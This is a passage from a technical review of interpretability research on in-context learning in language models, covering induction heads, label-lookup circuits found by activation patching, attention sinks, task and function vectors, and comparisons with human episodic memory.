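Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters mostly follows the rule and Pythia with 12 billion mostly copies.

Deleting the closest example confirmed that it was causing the errors. In Pythia 2.8B, the margin of the right answer over the copied one rose by 3.3 nats, enough to reverse the preference. In Qwen3 8B, the margin hardly changed. Yang and colleagues also blocked attention from the answer position to particular words. Blocking attention to "many" in the query shifted Qwen3 8B's margin from 8.9 nats in favor of the right answer to 1.5 nats in favor of the copied one.

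The better models' success does not show that they use rules instead of memory, because the right answer can also come from lookup in the context. Once the model has written "wug-or-", the only earlier place where a second ending follows "-or-" is in "zud-or-um", so an induction head that matched the latest text would copy "um". A head that used the word "many" as its cue would find "nak" instead. This second lookup also requires a template, like those in Swaminathan and colleagues' model, with one slot for each ending. The result is therefore evidence against completing the query from the single most similar demonstration, but not against assembling an answer from several retrieved pieces.

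The order in which these abilities appear during training supports this interpretation. OLMo-2 7B could already reproduce each ending separately when the requested word began to influence its answer more than the closest example did, which happened between the checkpoints at 336 and 630 billion tokens. Its choice among four answers rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and its written answers reached 15% accuracy only at about 3.6 trillion. The cue therefore changed long before the model could compose answers reliably. Several other training runs showed a similar order, though most of the 16 series examined never exceeded the accuracy threshold.

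The change happens much faster with practice. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on text in which 3% of the material defined endings and then used them. The copied answer's share fell from 82% to nearly zero within 50 million tokens. Ordinary passages that defined terms had no such effect. In a smaller model, the training worked equally well when the documents already showed every combination they tested, so the model didn't need practice at producing missing forms.

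These gains were mostly limited to tasks in the same form. A different set of exercises, in which SmolLM2 answered questions using definitions in rewritten real documents, didn't help with the endings. It did raise accuracy with made-up labels by about 17 points on two datasets and 4 on a third, and it raised accuracy with exchanged labels on all three. A small model can evidently get better at following such labels with the right training, although Wei and colleagues had concluded that this ability emerges with scale.

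### Predicting without stating the rule

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether a model that follows a rule can also state it. The rules were concepts such as "attribute 2 is high and attribute 5 is low or medium". Each input had seven or eight attributes, of which at most four mattered. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible concept. They then had to label new inputs and, separately, state the concept.

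Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, labelled new inputs correctly 67% to 83% of the time. When they applied their own stated rules, they were right only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They never identified exactly the right set of attributes, and on average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 as relevant, which is nearly all of them. The models did much better when the prompt gave the true rule, so applying a rule was not the main difficulty.

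Partial hints rarely corrected the stated rules. Naming the relevant attributes often helped when the rule required all its conditions to hold, but not when any one of them was enough. Supplying both the attributes and their permitted values usually led to the right concept, but adding a single wrong value for each attribute made recovery worse in 11 of 12 comparisons.

An associative memory would behave like this, because it can label a new input by its overall resemblance to the examples without working out which attributes matter. The long lists of attributes also fit a system that compares inputs on all their attributes. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model could use a rule internally that it can't put into words.

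The training results in *Beyond Prediction* make that possibility hard to dismiss. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64% of labels correctly and never recovered a concept of the most complex type. After training only on stating concepts, it recovered 96% of them, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell to 50%. So it could state the right rule and still fail to use it when asked only for a label. Training on both tasks brought both scores to about 97%. Since a model can be much better at either task than at the other, a failure to state the rule is little evidence about how the model predicts.

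Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that mathematically it does, but that experiments are needed to characterize it. The argument uses a standard framework in which a system learns if, given enough examples, it will probably reach a low error. De Wynter also tested four models on nine families of formal tasks with up to 100 demonstrations, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each model. Accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations, in tests designed to account for memorized answers, prompt wording and shifts between the examples and the queries.

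This definition is reasonable, but it concerns only performance. A memory that stores every example and returns the label of the nearest one can meet it on many tasks. The answer "yes, it is learning" is therefore evidence that the model uses the context rather than only recalling from its weights, but it doesn't help decide whether the model is doing lookup or running a learning algorithm.

### One pattern of answers, several mechanisms

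Performance can't separate the views even in the foo/bar task, if the reviews differ only in mood. Write $z_i=1$ for a happy review and $-1$ for a complaint, and $y_i=1$ for "foo" and $-1$ for "bar". Let $z$ be the mood of the query. A linear-attention memory gives the same score as one step of gradient descent, apart from its size:

$$
\text{score for foo}=z\sum_i y_i z_i
$$

Task inference considers two possible rules, "foo means happy" and "foo means unhappy". If they start out equally probable and each label has a chance $e$ of being wrong, the evidence for the first rule is

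$$
\log\frac{p(\text{foo means happy})}{p(\text{foo means unhappy})}=\log\frac{1-e}{e}\;\sum_i y_i z_i
$$

Both formulas contain the same sum. It is 4 when all four reviews are labelled correctly, −4 when the labels are swapped, 2 when one label is wrong, and zero on average when the labels are random. All three views therefore predict the same answer after each of these changes, and with a suitable scale their probabilities can nearly agree too.

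Reviews that differ in wording and subject give an experimenter more evidence, but a flexible learner still resembles a memory in its behaviour, and a task inferrer with a long enough list of possible tasks can imitate either. The views still differ about how the network reaches its answer. In a lookup, the query's final position collects labels from individual demonstrations, whereas in task inference the network should form some representation of the rule that it could apply to any query. Testing these claims requires intervening inside the network because they concern particular heads and vectors.

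## Tracing a lookup inside pretrained models

Gao and Gao made the most detailed interventions of this kind, on Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts resemble the foo/bar reviews, with two arbitrary labels and usually six or twelve demonstrations. In all three models, they found a lookup that matches the query to the demonstrations by class, such as complaint or praise. Other parts of the network switch the lookup on and work against the most recent label.

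### Patching and removing

Activation patching shows which part of a network carries a piece of information. Experimenters use two prompts that match token for token except in one place. For example, the second prompt might replace "Cold pasta after an hour of waiting" with a happy sentence of the same length and keep the label "bar". They run the model on both prompts and save its activations. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing the activation at one point in the network with the one saved from the second. If the margin moves most of the way to its value on the second prompt, that activation carried most of the difference.

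A patch that replaces too much is uninformative. When Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the margin in Qwen fell by 7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole drop, but this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so the difference can reach other positions only through those tokens' keys and values. Gao and Gao therefore rely on narrower patches, such as the values without the keys.

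Their other main method is to remove a head by replacing its output with its average over many prompts. Removing any twenty heads might damage a model, so Gao and Gao compare each set with a random set of the same size from the same layers. They also test each set on new prompts, because a set chosen for its large effect on one batch may have had that effect partly by chance.

### What the label tokens store

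To answer the soup query by lookup, the model needs to know that the pasta review was a complaint and that its label was "bar". Gao and Gao found both facts in the residual stream at the label token. They separated them by patching only the keys or only the values of the eight Qwen heads that picked out matching labels most sharply:

| Change to the prompt | Change in margin | Patching the eight heads' keys | Patching their values |
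|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Swapping the labels affects the head through the values, and changing a sentence affects it through the keys. Lookup in the context requires this arrangement, because the review determines where the head attends and the head then copies the label.

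The token "bar" contains nothing about pasta at first. About twenty heads in Qwen's layers 10 to 23 attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the residual stream at the label. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect. For a given task, the heads write along one direction, so complaints might have positive values along it and praise negative values.

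If the key contains only the class, the model isn't retrieving the nearest example. The pasta and waiter reviews would have the same key, so the soup review would match them equally well, even though it shares the word "cold" with only one of them. Relabeling either one would then have the same effect, as task inference predicts. Gao and Gao support this reading with a control in which replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats on average. However, the new sentence was presumably as likely to be closer to the query as further from it, so an effect of similarity within a class could have averaged out. Sorting the replacements by their similarity to the query would be a better test.

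It is also unclear how the right class gets into the key. Reviews differ in length and subject as well as mood. The heads might copy many features to every label, and the irrelevant ones would cancel in the vote, which would be pure lookup. Or they might copy mood because the demonstrations show that it matters, which would require the model to infer something about the task before the lookup. A direction that separates complaints from praise would appear in both cases, so finding one would not distinguish them.

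*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar route in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In their account, the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:", first collects the content of the sentence. The label token copies this content, and later heads at the query's colon find the labels with similar content and copy them. The first copying step was just as strong when a demonstration had the wrong label, so the model stores the pair as given. However, they also find that a label word with a meaning of its own then strengthens or weakens the matching content.

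### Matching the query

At the last arrow, the model has to represent the class of the soup review. In Qwen, much of this representation comes from two heads in layers 22 and 23. When Gao and Gao replaced the query with one of the other class, the margin changed by 1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of these two heads reproduced 40% of that change.

In Qwen, the vector that the two heads write is almost perpendicular to the class direction in the keys, with a cosine of 0.07. A Hopfield network compares the cue with the stored patterns directly, so it would find hardly any match. Qwen succeeds because the learned matrices that produce its query vectors and keys translate between the two codes. The directions that the later heads use for matching contain 64% of the vector's squared length, compared with 4% for a random set of directions.

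About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then attend to the labels whose class matches the query and copy them. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. The intact margin was only about 0.7 nats, so without these readers the model had essentially no preference for the right label. The lookup account predicts this kind of collapse. The rival views could accommodate this result by treating the readers as carrying evidence about the task, but the patching results make that explanation less natural, because the readers attend to particular demonstrations and copy their labels.

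No single reader is necessary, and removing the most important one lowers the margin by just 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao explain that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a total of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. But weak output can't be the only reason there are so many readers. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty, the margin fell by 0.89 nats. Making the other three four times as strong recovered only about half of that loss, so the seventeen must have carried information that the three lacked.

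This circuit is also less tidy than the diagram of an induction head because it involves so many heads. Gao and Gao kept a chosen set of heads and replaced the output of every other head at the query position. With 79 heads kept, Qwen retained about 60% of its margin. With 189 of its 1,152 heads kept, it did better than the intact model, because many of the replaced heads work against the answer. Since the rest of the prompt ran normally, the test shows that the kept heads are enough to read the labels, but not how the labels get their keys.

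Cho and colleagues got a smaller effect with ordinary labels. Llama 3 8B was right 68.6% of the time with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. Blocking attention from the query's last token to the demonstrated labels lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while blocking random connections lowered it by 0.1. By this measure, the lookup accounts for a little over half of what the demonstrations contribute. Preventing the label tokens from copying the content of their sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that other routes work in parallel. For instance, the colons before the labels may carry an earlier demonstration's result directly to the query.

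Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in their setting is retrieval, with no step that resembles fitting a rule or taking a gradient step. Their evidence for retrieval is stronger than their evidence against the alternatives. One step of gradient descent is the same calculation as an outer-product memory, so a single round of reading labels is consistent with both. But they found no sign of the repeated corrections that would distinguish gradient descent from a memory lookup.

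### A softmax law

Softmax shares must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when it has nothing to retrieve. The readers then attend mostly to the first token in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Gao and Gao include the sink in a formula for $m$, the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels:

$$
m=\frac{k\,e^{L}}{k\,e^{L}+(N-k)+s}
$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $k$ is the number whose class matches the query. $L$ is the score of a matching label relative to a non-matching one, so a non-matching label has weight 1. The constant $s$ is the combined weight of the sink and all other tokens that aren't labels.

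For example, suppose $L=3$ and $s=40$. With twelve demonstrations in two classes, six labels match and the head gives them 72% of its attention. With six classes, only two match and they get 45%. The sharpest readers in Qwen are similar, giving matching labels 60% to 80% of their attention with two classes and about 45% with six.

The formula is just softmax with similar tokens grouped together. Gao and Gao tested whether one set of constants describes a head as the prompt changes. On prompts with twelve demonstrations in two to six classes, the constants were accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of the 140 Qwen heads they examined and 124 of the 125 Llama heads. The same constants also predicted attention on prompts with one demonstration per class, with median errors of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama.

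The law fails at eighteen demonstrations. Median errors rose to 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the law overestimated the attention to matching labels in more than 90% of heads. One reader gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine, but the law predicts roughly a quarter for nine. Each head seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which is divided among more labels as matches are added. Gao and Gao do not know why. In an ordinary softmax memory with fixed scores, each additional match would take attention from everything else.

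### A signal that opens the lookup

Qwen retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six, whereas a simple lookup should work with one. The 20% is lower than guessing between two labels would give because the model often answers with no label at all. The model can still retrieve a label that appears only once if other labels in the prompt repeat, so retrieval depends on evidence from the whole prompt.

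Gao and Gao traced this evidence to sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9, which attend from each label to earlier copies of the same token. Other heads collect the result at the last arrow, where a single direction indicates whether any label has repeated. This signal, which they call a gate, lowers the sink's score relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three of the strongest readers. This reduces the ratio of the sink's weight to a matching label's by a factor of between 6 and 38, which frees attention for the labels.

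This account is incomplete. Removing the sixteen heads moved the signal only about halfway to the value it has when all the labels are different, and the source of the other half is unknown. Adding the signal to Qwen3-4B's prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 0.25 nats, with an interval that included zero, though doubling the dose raised it by 0.78. A single dose had a much clearer effect in the 0.6-, 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, raising the margin by 0.95 to 1.75 nats. Llama's gate is weak. The model gives a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

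A gate makes sense for a language model because most text contains no demonstrations, and copying an earlier word after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao tested this explanation by training transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. When looking up a label always gave the right answer, the models learned the lookup but no gate. When the lookup never helped on prompts without repeated labels, all four runs that learned the task developed a gate.

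The gate is a modest form of task inference. Before the readers use any particular demonstration, the model evaluates evidence about whether the prompt contains a mapping worth following. The associative memories in the theory section have no such step and always return something.

### Order and the latest label

Reordering the demonstrations did not change Qwen's mean margin on the lookup, but it shifted the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts. Because the typical margin is below one nat, a shift that large can reverse the answer.

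The reader heads attend more to recent demonstrations, with attention scores rising by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push the model's output away from the most recent label. With these heads removed, the model tends to favor whichever label came last.

Removing 24 brakes also raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. In Llama the figures were 1.90 and 0.12. The brakes correct a bias, but they also make the right answer much less probable. Gao and Gao attribute this to the brakes pushing against a label that the model is copying, which is often the right one. The model is therefore less confident, but its answer depends less on order. Gao and Gao expected training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, since recency does more harm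 there, but 400 steps of it had no such effect.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context*, had earlier traced recency to attention in Llama 7B and GPT-J. They found twelve important heads in each model, six that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar". They report that disabling the heads for the correct label cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, averaged over two tests, one where "foo" was right and one where "bar" was right. In Llama, disabling the foo heads cut accuracy from 86% to almost zero when "foo" was right but raised it from 89% to 99% when "bar" was right, so the model was answering "bar" nearly every time. The test therefore shows that these heads supply the labels. It doesn't show that the model lost its ability to match, because a model that had lost it would have been right about half the time.

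Yu and Ananiadou's prompts also always ended with two demonstrations that had the right label, so a model that repeated the latest label would have scored perfectly. When they varied the order, accuracy had standard deviations of 22 to 45 percentage points on the five datasets. They attribute this to the fact that attention scores depend on position as well as content. Removing the positional part from the twelve heads reduced the variation in accuracy by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J. Most of the order effect remained, and they suspect that position also affects what earlier layers collect.

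Cho and colleagues found a likely source of that remainder. A sentence's vectors are more similar when it appears at nearby positions than at distant ones, so a recent demonstration resembles the query partly because it is recent. These findings are all compatible with an associative memory whose measure of resemblance includes position.

### What the weights allow and add

Some rules never worked in Gao and Gao's experiments, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. These included rules about parity (odd or even), the third letter of a word and digits. In every such case, no layer represented the class linearly at the last arrow. The models did represent language, topic and sentiment there, and could match by those.

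To test whether the missing key was the obstacle, Gao and Gao inserted one by hand. They added a class direction at the labels that matched the query and at the query itself, and accuracy on parity prompts rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one of the two places had no effect. This shows that the readers can use a key for parity once it exists. But Gao and Gao had to choose the matching labels themselves, so they had already made the comparison that the model couldn't. The correlation between the classes the model represents and the rules it can follow is better evidence that the weights limit what it can match.

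The weights contribute much more when the labels are meaningful words. Gao and Gao used sentences about animals and food, for example, with "animal" and "food" as the labels, first correctly and then exchanged. Qwen3-4B's margin for the demonstrated label was 5.40 nats with the correct labels and 0.35 with the exchanged ones. If the demonstrations contribute $R$ and the meaning of the words contributes $P$, then

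$$
R+P=5.40,\qquad R-P=0.35
$$

which gives $R=2.87$ and $P=2.52$. So slightly less than half of the margin comes from what the words mean, and the results for SmolLM3 and Llama were similar. Wang and Sato derived the same kind of sum for small models.

The part that follows meaning lies outside the lookup circuit. Removing the feed-forward layers outside the circuit worsened performance by 3.8 nats with word labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. The part that follows the demonstrations uses the circuit, but with more heads than arbitrary labels need. The heads Gao and Gao first identified preserved only a quarter to a half of this part, and Gao and Gao had to add 110 more heads in Qwen to account for the rest.

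The balance between the two parts shifts with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the ratio of $P$ to $R$ fell from 1.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.73 at 8 billion, and the margin with exchanged labels rose from about zero to 1.05 nats. The smallest model already had the readers, the brakes and the gate. The ability to follow exchanged labels, which Wei and colleagues saw only in large models, can therefore emerge gradually as existing parts change in strength.

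These results cover only the choice between two classes of short sentences, with at most twelve demonstrations and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gao and Gao did not examine longer tasks or instructions, and a two-class key with one dimension may be a poor guide to how a model chooses among the 77 labels of Banking-77.

### Parallels with human memory

Psychologists study a similar kind of retrieval with free recall, in which people read a list of words and then repeat as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than before it. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) compare induction heads with an influential model of this behavior, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model.

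In the psychological model, each word is associated with a context that changes gradually as the list goes on:

$$
t_i=\rho\,t_{i-1}+\beta\,c_i
$$

The vector $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $c_i$ is what that word adds, $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector's length at one. If the words' contributions are perpendicular and $\beta=0.7$, then $\rho$ is about 0.71. Contexts one word apart have a dot product of 0.71, and those three words apart have 0.36. Recalling a word brings back its context, which cues the words around it. With $\beta=1$, successive contexts have nothing in common, and recall moves strictly from each word to the next.

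An induction head can work in the same two stages. One head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a second head uses that position to find the token that came next. This differs slightly from the usual circuit, in which the first head marks each token with its predecessor. The two matrices in the psychological model are outer-product memories. One maps words to contexts and the other maps contexts to words, so the model is mathematically close to a pair of linear attention heads.

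Strong induction heads in GPT-2 also show a human-like pattern. Their scores are highest at the next token and raised at neighboring tokens, especially later ones. Across twelve language models, the psychological model fitted the top induction heads with average errors of 0.05 to 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. In most of the language models tested, removing the 10% of heads that the psychological model fitted best harmed in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues define it, more than removing random heads did. But Ji-An and colleagues caution that those heads may matter for some reason other than their human-like pattern.

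The resemblance is much weaker in what models predict. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 shuffled words and then repeated a word from the middle. A person would tend to recall words from either side of it. Most of the models gave extra probability only to the next word in the list, though base Mistral favored repeating the same word and the Llama models barely favored any word. This may be partly because Ji-An and colleagues measured attention scores before the softmax, which greatly magnifies the differences between them. A neighboring token whose score is 3 lower than the next token's gets only 5% as much attention.

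Bajaj and colleagues also asked models to copy lists of 14 letters after seeing examples. Removing the 50 strongest induction heads from the instruction-tuned Llama lowered the probability of moving correctly to the next letter from 98% to 28%, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 90%. In the tuned Qwen, however, removing 100 random heads did as much damage as removing 100 induction heads. Still, these models seem better at reciting a list in order than at the looser recall that people show.

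Researchers who study human memory also ask how learning an association changes the way the items themselves are represented. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated one pair of tokens many times in each prompt and compared the final-layer vectors at the two tokens before and after the repetitions, using six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Once a model had learned the pair, vectors that started out dissimilar had become more alike, but those that started out moderately similar, with cosines of 0.55 to 0.75, had moved apart. Researchers using brain imaging have found a comparable separation of moderately similar items in one part of the human hippocampus. The vectors moved further apart when the second token resembled many other tokens that might have followed the first, so the new association seems to compete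 with what the model learned in training.

In a Hopfield network, similar patterns interfere with each other, and the network cannot separate them. A transformer that separated them as it read would have an advantage. But Kolling and colleagues did not alter the vectors to test whether the separation improves recall. Their result is also hard to interpret because they measured final-layer vectors, which serve mainly to predict the next token. In a prompt that alternates between two tokens, the vector at each token comes to predict the other token, so the measured changes may reflect those predictions more than any change in the stored items.

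## Tracing task representations and recall from the weights

The circuit that Gao and Gao traced copies labels from the prompt, so it cannot finish a prompt like this one:

```
Japan -> Tokyo
Egypt -> Cairo
Peru -> Lima
France ->
```

Given a few country-capital pairs followed by "France ->", language models answer "Paris", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Lookup in the context could at best return another country's capital, whereas recall from the weights and task inference could both produce "Paris", because the model learned about capitals in training. But "France ->" alone could equally lead to "French" or "Europe", so the demonstrations must contribute something. In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can carry most of what they contribute.

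### Moving a task between prompts

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, transferred the effect of the demonstrations from one prompt to another. For capitals, the procedure works like this:

1. Give the model several demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Brazil ->". Save the residual stream at the last arrow after a chosen middle layer. This is the task vector.
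2. Give the model only "France ->". After the same layer, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and read off the answer.

The task vector contains nothing about France, because the first prompt didn't mention it. In the second prompt, the later layers can attend only to "France" and the arrow, so the link between France and Paris has to come from the weights. LLaMA 13B, one of seven models tested, named the right capital 17% of the time without demonstrations, 84% with the task vector and 86% with demonstrations. Across 18 tasks, models using task vectors kept about 80% to 90% of their accuracy with demonstrations.

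Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another, where the model could still attend to the demonstrations. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from prompts that added "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. To choose which heads to use, they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that Japan might be paired with Lima, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. They kept the heads whose replacement did most to restore the right answer (ten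 of the 448 in GPT-J) and added up their averages. The sum is the function vector, which they added to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

The function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks, including capitals, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%, counting only queries that the model got right with ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means" with the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it. Success varies between models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function-vector scores for capitals of 1.00 in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and 0.48 in a base Mistral model.

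The heads that Todd and colleagues selected attend mostly to the demonstrated outputs, such as "Tokyo" and "Cairo", as the heads in a lookup would. But the averages are taken over many prompts with different countries, so information specific to Tokyo or Cairo largely cancels, leaving something the prompts have in common.

This common element seems to trigger a later computation, which for capitals would be the recall of a fact, and not just raise the scores of likely answers. When Hendel and colleagues converted the GPT-J task vector into words through the model's output layer, the top results included London, Paris, Berlin and Tokyo. For Pythia 12B, however, the same conversion gave mostly single letters and words like "the", although inserting the vector still produced the right capital 58% of the time. Todd and colleagues found that the output words a function vector encodes are not enough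 to reconstruct it, and that its effect dropped sharply when they added it in late layers.

### Removing the heads

If function vectors drive in-context learning, removing the heads that produce them should impair it more than removing induction heads does. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using twelve Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head separately on how strongly it attends to the right place in a repeated random sequence and on how much its average output restores performance on a task.

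The two kinds of head are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry the task, which could make induction heads look more important than they are.

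Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and sparing the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. With this control, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

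The result reversed when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads then mattered more, although the difference shrank as models got larger. So the earlier evidence for induction heads probably holds for ordinary text but doesn't extend to tasks defined by demonstrations.

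This is evidence against the claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning, but weaker evidence against lookup in general. On a task like naming capitals, copying can't supply the answer, so removing a model's copying heads does little harm. The induction score also measures exact repetition, whereas the readers that mattered so much in Gao and Gao's prompts match reviews by class. Which heads matter seems to depend on whether the answer is in the prompt.

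Some function-vector heads may start as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They never saw a head develop in the other direction. They speculate that induction is easier to learn and serves as a step towards the more abstract function-vector mechanism. This is plausible, since both kinds of head have to attend to earlier outputs, but nobody has shown that a model prevented from forming induction heads would fail to develop function-vector heads.

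### How the demonstrations combine

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a version of this idea, mainly on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the function vector that resulted. They repeated this for each demonstration, then fitted the vector $v$ from the full prompt as a weighted sum of the separate ones:

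$$
v\approx\sum_i w_i\,v_i
$$

Each weight $w_i$ corresponded to a position in the prompt, such as third of five, and was the same for every prompt in a batch. Even so, the sum and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the sum into a prompt without demonstrations also reproduced most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

A sum like this doesn't favor any of the rival views, since contributions from the demonstrations can add up under all of them. But the weight of each demonstration can distinguish lookup from task inference. In lookup the weight depends on how closely the demonstration resembles the query, and in task inference it depends on how clearly the demonstration identifies the task.

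Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts in which two-thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. For example, "put -> put" could show either the past tense or plain copying, whereas "go -> went" can't be copying. The function-vector heads attended more to the clear demonstrations. In one set of prompts, three of the ten demonstrations were clear. Those three got 32% of the attention when the demonstrations could not attend to one another and 61% when they could. On ordinary prompts, recent demonstrations mostly got more attention, and letting the demonstrations attend to one another spread the attention more evenly.

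To find the cause of this preference, Wang and colleagues changed the text from which the last token computes its query vectors. Changing only the query mainly reduced total attention to the demonstrations. Replacing the demonstrations in that text with ones from an unrelated task shifted attention from the clear demonstrations to the ambiguous ones. Some of this difference may arise because replacing the demonstrations changes many more words, and on capitalization tasks the query mattered more. Still, these heads seem to weigh demonstrations largely by what they reveal about the task, as task inference predicts.

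This doesn't contradict the label lookup in Gao and Gao's prompts, because the tasks require different information from their demonstrations. To classify a complaint about soup, the model can use the label given to other complaints. But Egypt's capital is no more useful than Japan's for working out France's, so similarity between countries would be a poor basis for weighting the demonstrations.

### Where one vector is not enough

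Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for the limits of task vectors in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better, and this improvement roughly matched the rise in the model's own accuracy. The exceptions were two tasks that involved counting the colors or the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of the model's ordinary accuracy on these tasks, though the model had improved a lot. Counting requires the model to track a running state, which one vector at one layer may not be able to restart.

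Li and colleagues used question-and-answer prompts and found that the vector that transferred the task formed at the colon just before the answer. Vectors from other punctuation and formatting tokens almost never transferred it, although a simple classifier could identify the task from nearly any of those tokens. The model therefore represents the task's identity through most of the prompt, but forms a usable version only just before the answer.

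This matters for prompts that ask for several things at once. The vector from the colon could support a longer answer in some tasks that repeated one operation on several words or worked on a whole list. But when an answer combined the results of different tasks on different words, the vector supported only the first result. The information for later results appeared at the commas before them, and inserting vectors at the commas alone didn't restore the whole task. So Hendel and colleagues' account, that the model compresses the demonstrations into one vector and then applies it, fits most of the simple tasks and some longer ones, but not counting or answers that combine different tasks. Li and colleagues moved only one token at one layer at a time, so a method that moves more might recover more.

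### Narrowing the memories, then choosing one

Choraria and colleagues offer the most explicit theory of how a context could cue facts in the weights. The bias that the context gives to each stored memory comes from a gate, which the context can open more or less:

$$
\text{score}_i=m_i\cdot x+\lambda\,g_i
$$

Here $m_i$ is the stored pattern, $x$ is the query's representation, $g_i$ is how far the gate is open, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the context. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in a modern Hopfield network.

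The table uses invented scores for the prompt about capitals. The query gives "French" 2.5, "Paris" 2 and the others 0, while the context adds 3 to every capital.

| Word | Query alone | Context alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 34% | 33% | 74% |
| Tokyo | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| Cairo | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| French | 56% | 2% | 6% |

Neither source of information is enough, but together they pick out Paris.

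Choraria and colleagues prove that the network retrieves the right memory with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ if its score exceeds every other score by

$$
\frac1b\,\ln\frac{(1-\epsilon)(N-1)}{\epsilon}
$$

where $N$ is the number of memories and $b$ is the sharpness. With 50 memories and $b=3.5$, the settings of one of their simulations, a 90% guarantee requires a lead of 1.74. If the memories have length one, even a perfect query rarely provides a lead of more than 1, because some other memory usually points in a partly similar direction. The context has to supply the rest.

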